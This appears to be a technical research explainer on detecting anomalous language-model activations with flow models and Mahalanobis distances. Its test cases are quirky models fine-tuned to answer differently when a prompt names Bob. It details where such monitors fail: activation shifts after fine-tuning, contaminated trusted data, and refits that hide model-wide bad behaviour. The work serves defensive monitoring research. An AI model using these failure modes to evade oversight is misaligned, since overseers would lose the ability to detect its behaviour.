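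$$S=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two group means and the denominator is the total variance of all test activations. Plotted against *S*, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations followed an S-shaped curve with few exceptions. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

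These values look small because the total variance is summed over thousands of directions. If the variance were equal in all 4,096 directions, an *S* of 0.01 would put the two means 6.4 standard deviations apart. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so how easily a shift with a given *S* can be detected depends on its direction. Computing *S* also requires knowing which prompts are Bob's, so *S* can be used to explain a result but not to predict one in deployment.

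Llama separated Alice from Bob less than the study's other model, Mistral 7B, did, and its anomalies were harder to detect. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged 81.6% on Mistral and 74.1% on Llama. The best method, quantum entropy, reached 93.6% and 79.1%. It gives more weight to directions in which the unlabelled test data vary more than the trusted data. This helps most when many anomalies differ from normal inputs in the same way, as Bob's prompts do.

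Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and another counted sparse-autoencoder features that the trusted data had never activated. Their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across data sets and layers. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC had a correlation of only 0.60 with that of a detector based on how parts of the network affect the answer, but combining the two kinds of signal did not improve detection.

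Weakly quirky models were generally harder to monitor, but this only partly explains the detectors' failures. The detectors also did poorly on sentiment, where Llama had clearly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked on every model and task. Low separation cannot be the main reason the prior density failed on addition and subtraction, because the Mahalanobis distance performed almost perfectly on both.

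### Did a shift cause the failure?

EleutherAI suggests that either the fine-tuning or the quirky prompts had moved the latents away from the prior. Research on fine-tuning makes the first explanation plausible. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations on unrelated random web text before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The average difference over the first few tokens revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with access to this difference identified the broad objective for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for the best agent without it.

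Quirky fine-tuning is narrow in this sense, because each model trains on one kind of question. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, broad chat training left little or no such trace, and mixing even one unrelated text into every ten training texts considerably reduced the trace left by narrow training. A flow may therefore remain much more accurate after some kinds of fine-tuning than after others.

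*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measures how far fine-tuning moves activations. The metric is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at the same token, after scaling both to the same length, divided by the natural variance between neutral prompts. For 20 lightly fine-tuned versions of each of four models, the medians were between 0.09 and 0.18 on neutral prompts and between 0.26 and 0.72 on prompts related to the fine-tuning.

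A value of 0.09 corresponds to a shift of 0.3 standard deviations per entry, which made a detector flag 99% of ordinary inputs in the earlier calculation. In that calculation, every latent moves in the same direction and by the same amount in every entry. If fine-tuning moves different activations in different directions, the distribution as a whole may shift less.

Other tools often still work after such changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied a pair of networks that describe an activation in words and reconstruct it from the description. Trained on the original model, the pair worked almost as well on most of the lightly fine-tuned models. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, where the share of variance it reconstructed fell by 0.31 on related prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that linear probes,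 which read a property from one direction in the activations, often still work after instruction tuning. Movement in other directions need not affect a probe, but the prior density adds up deviations in every direction, so it is likely to be more fragile.

The deepest layers may be the most affected. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of the language model Dream-7B also worked on its instruction-tuned version at layers 1 to 23 but not at layer 27, the deepest one tested. That would fit the reversed subtraction result at layer 29 of Llama's 32 layers, although one data set on a different model is weak evidence.

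The prompts could also have caused the failure without any fine-tuning. A flow trained on varied text maps the whole mixture to the prior, so a narrow part of that mixture occupies only a region of the prior. Short templated questions may therefore have latents far from the origin even in the base model. Harder questions can shift the activations further. In an earlier post, EleutherAI plotted activations from layer 16 of Mistral for questions about city populations. The direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, and the next separated easy questions from hard ones.

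A third possible explanation is that the score omits the volume term. EleutherAI's post describes the score as the prior density of the transformed activation, which doesn't include this term. If the flow stretched space differently around Alice's and Bob's activations, the full density might have separated them. But Johnston and colleagues describe what appears to be the same score as the activations' density under the flow, which would include the term. If their wording is exact, a missing volume term can't explain the failure.

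The two scores differ in covariance as well as in centre. The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance of the trusted latents, which probably vary very little in many directions because the questions are templated. Suppose Alice's latents have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and Bob's lie 1 unit away. That gap is ten standard deviations under the Mahalanobis distance but only one under the prior, which is ordinary for one of 4,096 dimensions. The refitted covariance could therefore explain much of the improvement even if the mean had hardly moved.

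No control in the experiment separates these explanations, but several would be cheap:

- Checking whether the trusted latents have mean 0 and variance 1 would show directly whether they still follow the prior.
- Running the same prompts through the base model would isolate the effect of the prompts, and running the flow's original kind of text through the fine-tuned model would isolate the effect of fine-tuning.
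- Subtracting the trusted mean, but keeping the Laplace density, would separate the effect of the mean from that of the covariance.
- Adding the volume term to the existing scores would settle whether its omission mattered.

### Why raw activations did as well as latents

EleutherAI found the match between latents and raw activations somewhat surprising, because a flow should change the distribution of activations considerably. But no invertible affine map can change the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the latent is *z* = *Ah* + *b*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. The refitted mean is then *Aμ* + *b* and the refitted covariance is *A*Σ*A*<sup>⊤</sup>, so the squared distance is

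$$(h-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A(h-\mu)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

The matrices cancel, so each input has the same distance before and after the map. The match would be explained if the flow were almost affine on the quirky prompts. A flow that bends space strongly elsewhere could still be almost affine there, because similar prompts may occupy a small region that the flow bends only slightly. This explanation is inferred from the algebra, and nobody has tested it on these flows.

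The identity also requires an invertible covariance matrix. If there are too few trusted activations to make the matrix invertible, a detector may ignore the directions in which those activations do not vary. An affine map can then change the distance by mixing the ignored directions with the others.

A simpler explanation for the match is that any reasonable detector will give similar AUROC values if Alice and Bob are either far apart or indistinguishable. On Llama, the count of new sparse-autoencoder features also averaged 73.7%, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on latents, although a sparse autoencoder is far from affine. A better test would compare the two Mahalanobis distances input by input, or measure how much of the variation in the latents a linear function of the activations can predict.

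An affine map has a constant volume term, like a uniformly scaling flow. If the flow was nearly affine on these prompts, adding the volume term would probably have changed little, and a shift in the mean or covariance would be the more likely cause of the failure. But small variations can add up over 4,096 entries, so the term's variation would still need measuring.

### Correcting for a shift

The remedy that takes the least compute is to keep the flow and refit the mean and covariance of its latents, as EleutherAI did. This requires running trusted inputs through the deployed model, because activations from the old model would reproduce the old mean. If each latent has 4,096 entries, estimating an invertible covariance matrix requires at least 4,097 latents, and a reliable estimate requires many more. With less data, one can refit only the mean or add a little variance in every direction.

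If the match with raw activations is typical, refitting makes the flow redundant, because a Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations needs the same trusted data but no flow. *AltUB* (2022) alternates between training the flow and updating its base distribution. This makes the prior fit the training data better, but adapting to a later shift would still require new data.

Trusted data that contain anomalies can hide the anomalies that resemble them. Suppose a share *π* of the refit data are anomalies whose centre lies *k* standard deviations from that of the ordinary inputs. They pull the mean towards themselves and widen the variance in their own direction. The refitted squared distance of their centre is

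$$D^2=\frac{(1-\pi)^2k^2}{1+\pi(1-\pi)k^2}.$$

With 10% contamination, anomalies three standard deviations away appear to be only two away. Their apparent distance *D* never exceeds three, because *D*² rises towards (1 − *π*)/*π* = 9 as their true distance *k* grows.

*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit such contamination when a detector adapts to unlabelled data. Its method learns to reconstruct the inputs that the existing detector most confidently classifies as normal, and avoids learning those it most confidently classifies as anomalous. The method had the best overall results on 15 tabular data sets with artificial shifts. But it selects these inputs using the old scores. If ordinary latents have moved to (3, 0) and anomalies are at (0, 0), the old prior density would be highest for the anomalies, so the method would select them as normal examples.

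Refitting can also hide a change that affects every input. If fine-tuning has made a model behave badly on all prompts, its activations on trusted prompts already reflect the bad behaviour, and the refitted detector will score them as normal. Keeping the original detector and applying it to whole batches would preserve some evidence of the change, but it would also raise alarms after every harmless update.

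Retraining the flow on trusted activations from the deployed model removes the mismatch more thoroughly than a refit, because the new latents should follow the prior again. Retraining needs far more data, since the flow has to learn the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and covariance. It can also make the flow worse on inputs it was trained on earlier. *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that CS-Flow, a flow-based defect detector, had an average AUROC of 53.9% after training on the 15 products of MVTec AD one after another, with 99.7% on zippers but 12.9% on bottles. The retraining data therefore needs to include examples of every kind of input that should still count as normal.

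Neither remedy helps if the trusted data differ from ordinary use. The easy science questions came from the deployed model and nobody doubted them, but they did not represent the hard ones. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Hard questions could therefore look unusual whoever the prompt named, which may be why the Mahalanobis distances fell below 40% there.

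Using the full density needs no new data, but it only adds the missing volume term. The full density still describes the activation distribution before the shift. In the two-dimensional example, if the flow only whitens the activations, the full density gives the same 5% and 62% as the prior density.

Scoring inputs by the ratio of two flow densities, one fitted to normal activations and one to a background, can cancel part of a shift. Suppose the two densities are unit-variance Gaussians centred at (0, 0) and (0, 3). The log of their ratio is then 4.5 − 3*z*₂, which depends only on the second entry of the latent. Moving all inputs by (10, 0) therefore leaves the scores unchanged, and the ratio still separates ordinary inputs centred at (10, 0) from anomalies centred at (10, 3) with an AUROC of 98%. A shift along the second entry would add the same amount to every score, which preserves the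 ranking but makes the old threshold wrong.

This works so well only because the two Gaussians have the same covariance and the background lies exactly where the anomalies were. With different covariances, the ratio again depends on the size of the shift. Johnston and colleagues tried a Gaussian version on Mistral, dividing the density fitted to trusted data by one fitted to unlabelled test data. It averaged 82.8%, barely above the 81.6% of the Mahalanobis distance. A related score, a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, did worse than the ordinary distance in preliminary experiments. Neither experiment used a ratio of flows, which would also need enough background data to train the second flow.

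If the cause of the shift is known in advance, a detector can ignore the directions in which that cause moves activations. *NFAD* (2026) changes the brightness, colour or background of normal pictures, records how their features move, and removes the main directions of movement before scoring whole images. This needs pairs of altered and unaltered normal inputs but no anomalies. Running the same trusted prompts through a language model before and after fine-tuning would give similar pairs. However, the detector can no longer detect an anomaly that lies only in the removed directions, such as the one at the origin when ordinary latents have moved to (3, 0).

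## Can flow models of language-model activations serve as detectors?

Since February 2026, several groups have trained large flow models on language-model activations, mainly to steer what the language models write. A flow that has learned what ordinary activations look like could in principle also flag unusual ones. None of the papers introducing these flows tests this, so the case for using them as detectors relies on how they work and on results from other kinds of data.

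### Following a velocity field

These models are continuous flows, which move an activation gradually instead of passing it through a fixed stack of invertible layers. A neural network computes a velocity *u*(*z*, *t*) for every point *z* and every time *t* from 0 to 1. The activation *h* is the starting point *z*(0), and it moves according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = u(z,t)$$

until time 1, when it reaches its latent *z*(1). A solver approximates this path by computing the velocity, moving a short distance in that direction and repeating. Running the equation backwards from Gaussian noise produces a new activation.

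Flow matching trains the network without solving the equation. Each training step draws an activation *h*, a Gaussian noise vector *ε* and a random time *t*, and mixes the first two into *z*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *t*)*h* + *tε*. Travelling in a straight line from *h* to *ε* requires the constant velocity *ε* − *h*, so the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|u(z_t,t)-(\varepsilon-h)\|^2.$$

The paths between many pairs of activation and noise pass through the same point, and the network's input does not identify the pair. The best prediction is therefore the average velocity of those pairs. Following this average still carries the whole distribution of activations to the Gaussian, but the path each activation takes usually bends.

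The density depends on how the flow stretches space along the way. A small cloud of points expands where the velocities point away from each other, at a rate equal to the divergence of *u*, the sum of the derivatives ∂*u*<sub>i</sub>/∂*z*<sub>i</sub>. Adding up this expansion gives the volume term:

$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot u(z(t),t)\,dt.$$

We can check this with the one-dimensional field *u* = *az*. Its solution is *z*(1) = *h*e<sup>a</sup>, and its divergence is *a* everywhere, so the log density is −½ log 2π − *h*²e<sup>2a</sup>/2 + *a*. This is the log density of a Gaussian with standard deviation e<sup>−a</sup>, which is correct because the flow multiplies every value by e<sup>a</sup> to reach a standard deviation of 1. With *a* = log 2, the flow maps the activation 0.5 to 1. The log prior density there is −1.419, and adding *a* ≈ 0.693 gives −0.726, which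 is the log density at 0.5 of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5.

### The cost of the divergence

Computing the divergence exactly requires a separate derivative calculation for every entry of the activation at each step of the path. With 4,096 entries and 20 steps, that makes 81,920 calculations per token.

Hutchinson's estimator avoids most of this work. It draws a random vector *v* whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes *v*<sup>⊤</sup>*Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity. Automatic differentiation can compute this without building *J*. For example, suppose *J* has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), so the divergence is 1 + 3 = 4. The vector (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 0, so their average is correct but each estimate alone is off by 4.

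In high dimensions, the choice of random vector can greatly affect the error of the divergence estimate. If *u* = *z* in 4,096 dimensions, the divergence is 4,096. A vector of Gaussian entries gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 91, twice that of the log prior density for a standard Gaussian. A vector of random +1s and −1s gives the exact value, because every squared entry is 1. Real velocity fields also have off-diagonal derivatives, which can add error with either kind of vector, so one would have to average the estimates from several vectors and check that the ranking of activations no longer changes.

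### The Generative Latent Prior

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained continuous flows, which they call Generative Latent Priors (GLPs), on activations from two Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters. Each GLP models the activations of one middle layer, either layer 7 of the smaller Llama, where each activation has 2,048 entries, or layer 15 of the larger one, where each has 4,096. The training data were a billion activations from web text, one per token, and the flow treats each token separately. The largest flow for the smaller Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as that Llama.

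Luo and colleagues measured quality by generating 50,000 activations from noise and comparing them with 50,000 real ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which depends only on the mean and covariance of each set. The table also gives the distance for reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder and the distance between two sets of real activations. The latter is not zero because the sets are finite.

| Activations | Largest GLP | Sparse autoencoder | Two real sets |
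|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.53 | 1.99 | 0.22 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 6.91 | 2.60 |

The GLP clearly scores better than the autoencoder on Fréchet distance, but this metric is a weak test for a detector because it depends only on the mean and covariance. A Gaussian fitted to the training activations would score about as well as real activations do. The GLP's distances are more than twice those of real activations, so it has not reproduced even the mean and covariance exactly. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean and covariance estimated directly from the data.

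A second test is harder to pass by matching only the mean and covariance of real activations. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations with noise in equal parts, used the flow to remove the noise, and inserted the results into Llama. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. The flow had evidently learned enough about ordinary activations to recover most of the information hidden by the noise.

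The main application of these flow models is steering, which adds a vector to activations to change what the language model writes. Strong steering often makes the text less fluent, perhaps because the language model does not normally produce such activations. Adding noise to a steered activation and then running the flow back improved fluency at the same steering strength.

Luo and colleagues also used single units inside the GLP to recognise concepts such as baseball. Over 113 tasks on the larger Llama, the best units reached an average AUROC of 87%, compared with 82% for the best of Llama's own neurons. However, choosing those units requires labelled examples, which are not available for unknown anomalies. Luo and colleagues mention out-of-distribution detection only as future work, suggesting that a high flow-matching loss might indicate an unusual activation.

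### Steered protein activations

The nearest thing to a test of that suggestion comes from biology. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained GLPs on activations from ESM-2, a family of networks that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. Each activation has 320 entries in the smaller network they used and 1,280 in the larger. The best flow for the smaller network was trained on 500 million activations, and the Fréchet distance between its samples and real activations was 2.4 times the distance between two sets of real activations. For the larger network, with 100 million training activations, the ratio was 3.9.

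Hinjos and Urcelay steered activations of the smaller network towards hydrophobic (water-repelling) proteins, keeping each activation's length fixed, and measured the flow-matching loss. The loss rose steadily from 0.869 to 1.743 as the steering got stronger. For comparison, a network that has learned nothing has a loss of about 2. Adding noise and running the flow back reduced the loss to 0.944.

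The loss therefore responds to activations that the network would not normally produce, even when their length does not distinguish them. But these figures are averages, and we cannot calculate an AUROC or a false alarm rate from them without knowing the spread of individual losses. The strongest steering also turned each activation by about 33 degrees, and a natural anomaly may be much subtler.

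They also found that, without steering, repeatedly masking and regenerating parts of a protein moved both hydrophobic and hydrophilic proteins towards intermediate hydrophobicity. When the flow corrected the activations during this process, both groups became more hydrophobic. The flow apparently treats a particular composition as typical, so a detector built on it might falsely flag ordinary hydrophilic proteins.

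### Classifying by reconstruction

In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained flows on the activations of three instruction-tuned models with between one and seven billion parameters. Their network also receives a written condition, such as "Be helpful", so one flow can represent the activations that go with many behaviours.

The same flow can classify an activation. For each candidate label, the flow carries the activation part of the way to noise and back, and the predicted label is the one whose result lies closest to the original. On ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, this reached AUROCs of 88%, 90% and 92% on the three models. The best competing method, a trained edit of the model's activations, reached 89%, 87% and 86%.

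It is odd that this works, because an exact solver that followed the same field backward and then forward would return every activation unchanged. The error must come largely from the solver's finite steps. For the field *u* = *az*, one step of size Δ back and one forward turn *z* into (1 − *a*²Δ²)*z*. With *a* = 1, a step of 0.1 leaves an error of 1%, and a step of 0.01 leaves 0.01%. The score therefore depends on the step size and on how strongly the field varies around an activation. It is not a density, although it evidently carries information about toxicity.

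Like any classifier, the method labels even activations that fit neither class. To detect these activations, it would need a threshold on the lowest reconstruction error, which Shi and colleagues do not test.

Other steering flows, such as those in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), move activations towards a desired behaviour instead of a known noise distribution, so they provide no density.

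### Densities without detection, and detection without flows

No paper on the GLP, its protein version or these steering flows reports the log density of an activation or an AUROC for out-of-distribution detection. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) computes exact densities for vectors that replace written reasoning steps in a language model, but uses them to generate such vectors rather than for detection. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) flags hidden states of low density using a probabilistic circuit, another kind of model with an exact density. Its training also pushes the states of known hallucinations into low-density regions, so it needs labelled hallucinations.

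Barkley and colleagues' diffusion-based detector, which they ran on Qwen3-4B, is closer to a flow-based detector because diffusion models and flow matching are closely related. However, it did not use a density either, and it performed only as well as a Gaussian.

### Scoring by velocity

Continuous flows have served as detectors on other data, often with scores that avoid computing the divergence. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions per second, and its first filter must select which ones to keep in less than a microsecond. In *It's not a FAD*, Vaselli, Pierini and colleagues (2025) trained a small continuous flow on 3.5 million ordinary collisions, each described by 57 numbers. Solving the flow's differential equation would take too long, so they evaluate the network once, at the collision, and use the squared length of the velocity as the anomaly score. They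 reason that an unusual collision needs a larger velocity to reach the prior.

The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for four simulated kinds of new particle. The prior density is computed from a two-step path and omits the volume term. The last two columns give results for the earlier detector, an autoencoder, which compresses its input.

| Anomaly | Velocity | Prior density | Autoencoder, retrained | Autoencoder, as first published |
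|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leptoquark | 80 | 80 | 60 | 92 |
| Neutral particle, to four leptons | 82 | 88 | 67 | 94 |
| Charged particle, to tau and neutrino | 84 | 86 | 64 | 94 |
| Neutral particle, to two taus | 68 | 69 | 57 | 81 |

The velocity did nearly as well as the prior density, and computing it took 315 nanoseconds on a programmable chip. Both beat the autoencoder that Vaselli and colleagues trained themselves, but neither matched the published one. They attribute the difference between the autoencoders partly to how each study prepared its data, so it is unclear how well the flow compares with autoencoders.

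The velocity score may also use little of what the flow has learned. At the data end of the path, the point is the input itself and contains no information about the noise. Because the noise averages zero, the ideal velocity there is −*h*. A perfectly trained flow would therefore give a score equal to the squared length of the standardised input, which can be computed without a flow. The collider network has only 16 units in each hidden layer and cannot reproduce all 57 input values, so its score will differ somewhat. It should still have to outperform the squared length as a baseline.

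Evaluating the velocity a little further along the path would be more informative. For Gaussian data with standard deviation *s* in some direction, the ideal velocity in that direction is

$$u(z,t)=\frac{t-(1-t)s^2}{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}\,z.$$

At *t* = 0 the factor is −1 for every *s*. At *t* = 0.1 it is −0.98 for *s* = 1 and 9.9 for *s* = 0.01, so the squared velocity weights a deviation in the narrow direction about 100 times as heavily as the same deviation in the wide one. The squared Mahalanobis distance would weight it 10,000 times as heavily. Activations often have such narrow directions, so whether this score detects anything could depend on the choice of time.

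Other detectors also use the velocity without computing a density. *Flow Mismatching* (2026) looks for discrepancies in the velocity on images, and *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) measures how far an input remains from its target after a single step.

Later collider work kept the full density and reduced the computation by distilling the flow. Abson and colleagues trained a small network to predict a rank-based version of a much larger Real NVP flow's score, and *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (2026) condenses the same flow into a formula. The same approach could make it practical to compute a density score for every token a language model processes, if the small network remains accurate on unusual activations, which will be rare in its training data.

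### The shape of the path

In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared scores based on density with scores based on the shape of the flow's path. They used a speech generator, trained by flow matching on about 100,000 hours of recordings, to find mispronounced sounds in 5,180 utterances by children. To score each sound, they ran the flow on the whole recording for context but counted the divergence and prior density only over the entries belonging to that sound.

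Two of the scores measure how straight the path is. One divides the distance between the path's ends by the path's length, and the other averages how well the direction travelled so far agrees with the overall direction. The table gives AUROCs in percent. The relative version of each score compares the score under two conditions, such as different contexts.

| Score | On its own | Relative |
|---|---|---|
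| Full density | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| Prior density | 54.5 | 59.6 |
| Closeness of latent length to its typical value | 57.8 | 39.1 |
| Straightness, from distances | 52.5 | 70.1 |
| Straightness, from directions | 51.6 | 73.8 |

Here, the volume term raised the AUROC by about ten points on its own and seven in the relative version. The flow mapped both correct and incorrect sounds close to the Gaussian, and much of the difference between them was in how it compressed them. Straightness was nearly useless until Cao and colleagues made it relative, and then it outperformed the density. A detector based on speech recognition reached 91.5%, so none of these scores would be the first choice for the task.

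Straightness scores may not work as well for activations. If activations already follow a standard Gaussian, the formula above gives the path *h*√((1 − *t*)² + *t*²). Along this path, the activation shrinks to 71% of its original length by the halfway point, then returns to where it began. The distance between the path's ends is zero, so the first straightness score is zero for every perfectly normal activation. Paths are much straighter when context nearly determines the data, as a transcript and a voice sample do for speech, but the GLP has no such context.

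### Which scores to try on activations

A trained GLP is enough to compute most of these scores without further training:

| Score | Work per activation |
|---|---|
| Velocity length | One evaluation of the network |
| Flow-matching loss | One evaluation per random draw of noise and time, averaged over several |
| Prior density, straightness | One evaluation per solver step |
| Reconstruction error | One evaluation per step, in both directions |
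| Full density | One evaluation per step, plus the estimate of the divergence |

The GLP for the larger Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, so a path of 20 steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as Llama uses per token. Computing a single velocity takes less than half as much as running Llama. Local scores that treat neighbouring tokens as context would need a new flow, because the GLP processes one token at a time.

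Before testing the detector on anomalies, one would have to check that held-out latents follow the prior, as with any flow, and that doubling the number of solver steps does not change the scores. The baselines should include the Mahalanobis distance and the norm of the same activations.

A shift in the activations could also make these scores, including the full density, unreliable, as it did for EleutherAI's flow on Llama 3.1. When Luo and colleagues applied the GLP to the instruction-tuned version of the larger Llama, the loss added by its reconstructions rose from 0.051 to 0.086. The loss added by the autoencoder's rose slightly less, from a much higher starting point (0.198 to 0.222). The flow remained useful for reconstruction, but each reconstruction starts from a mixture that still contains half of the shifted activation, so the density of ordinary activations could fall substantially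 without showing up in this test.

A detector has to turn scores for tokens into a decision about a prompt. Averaging the scores can hide one strange token among a hundred ordinary ones. Taking the highest score avoids this but causes more false alarms. If each ordinary token has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 63% of ordinary 100-token prompts will contain at least one that does. The threshold would therefore have to be set using scores for whole prompts, even though the flow was trained on single tokens.
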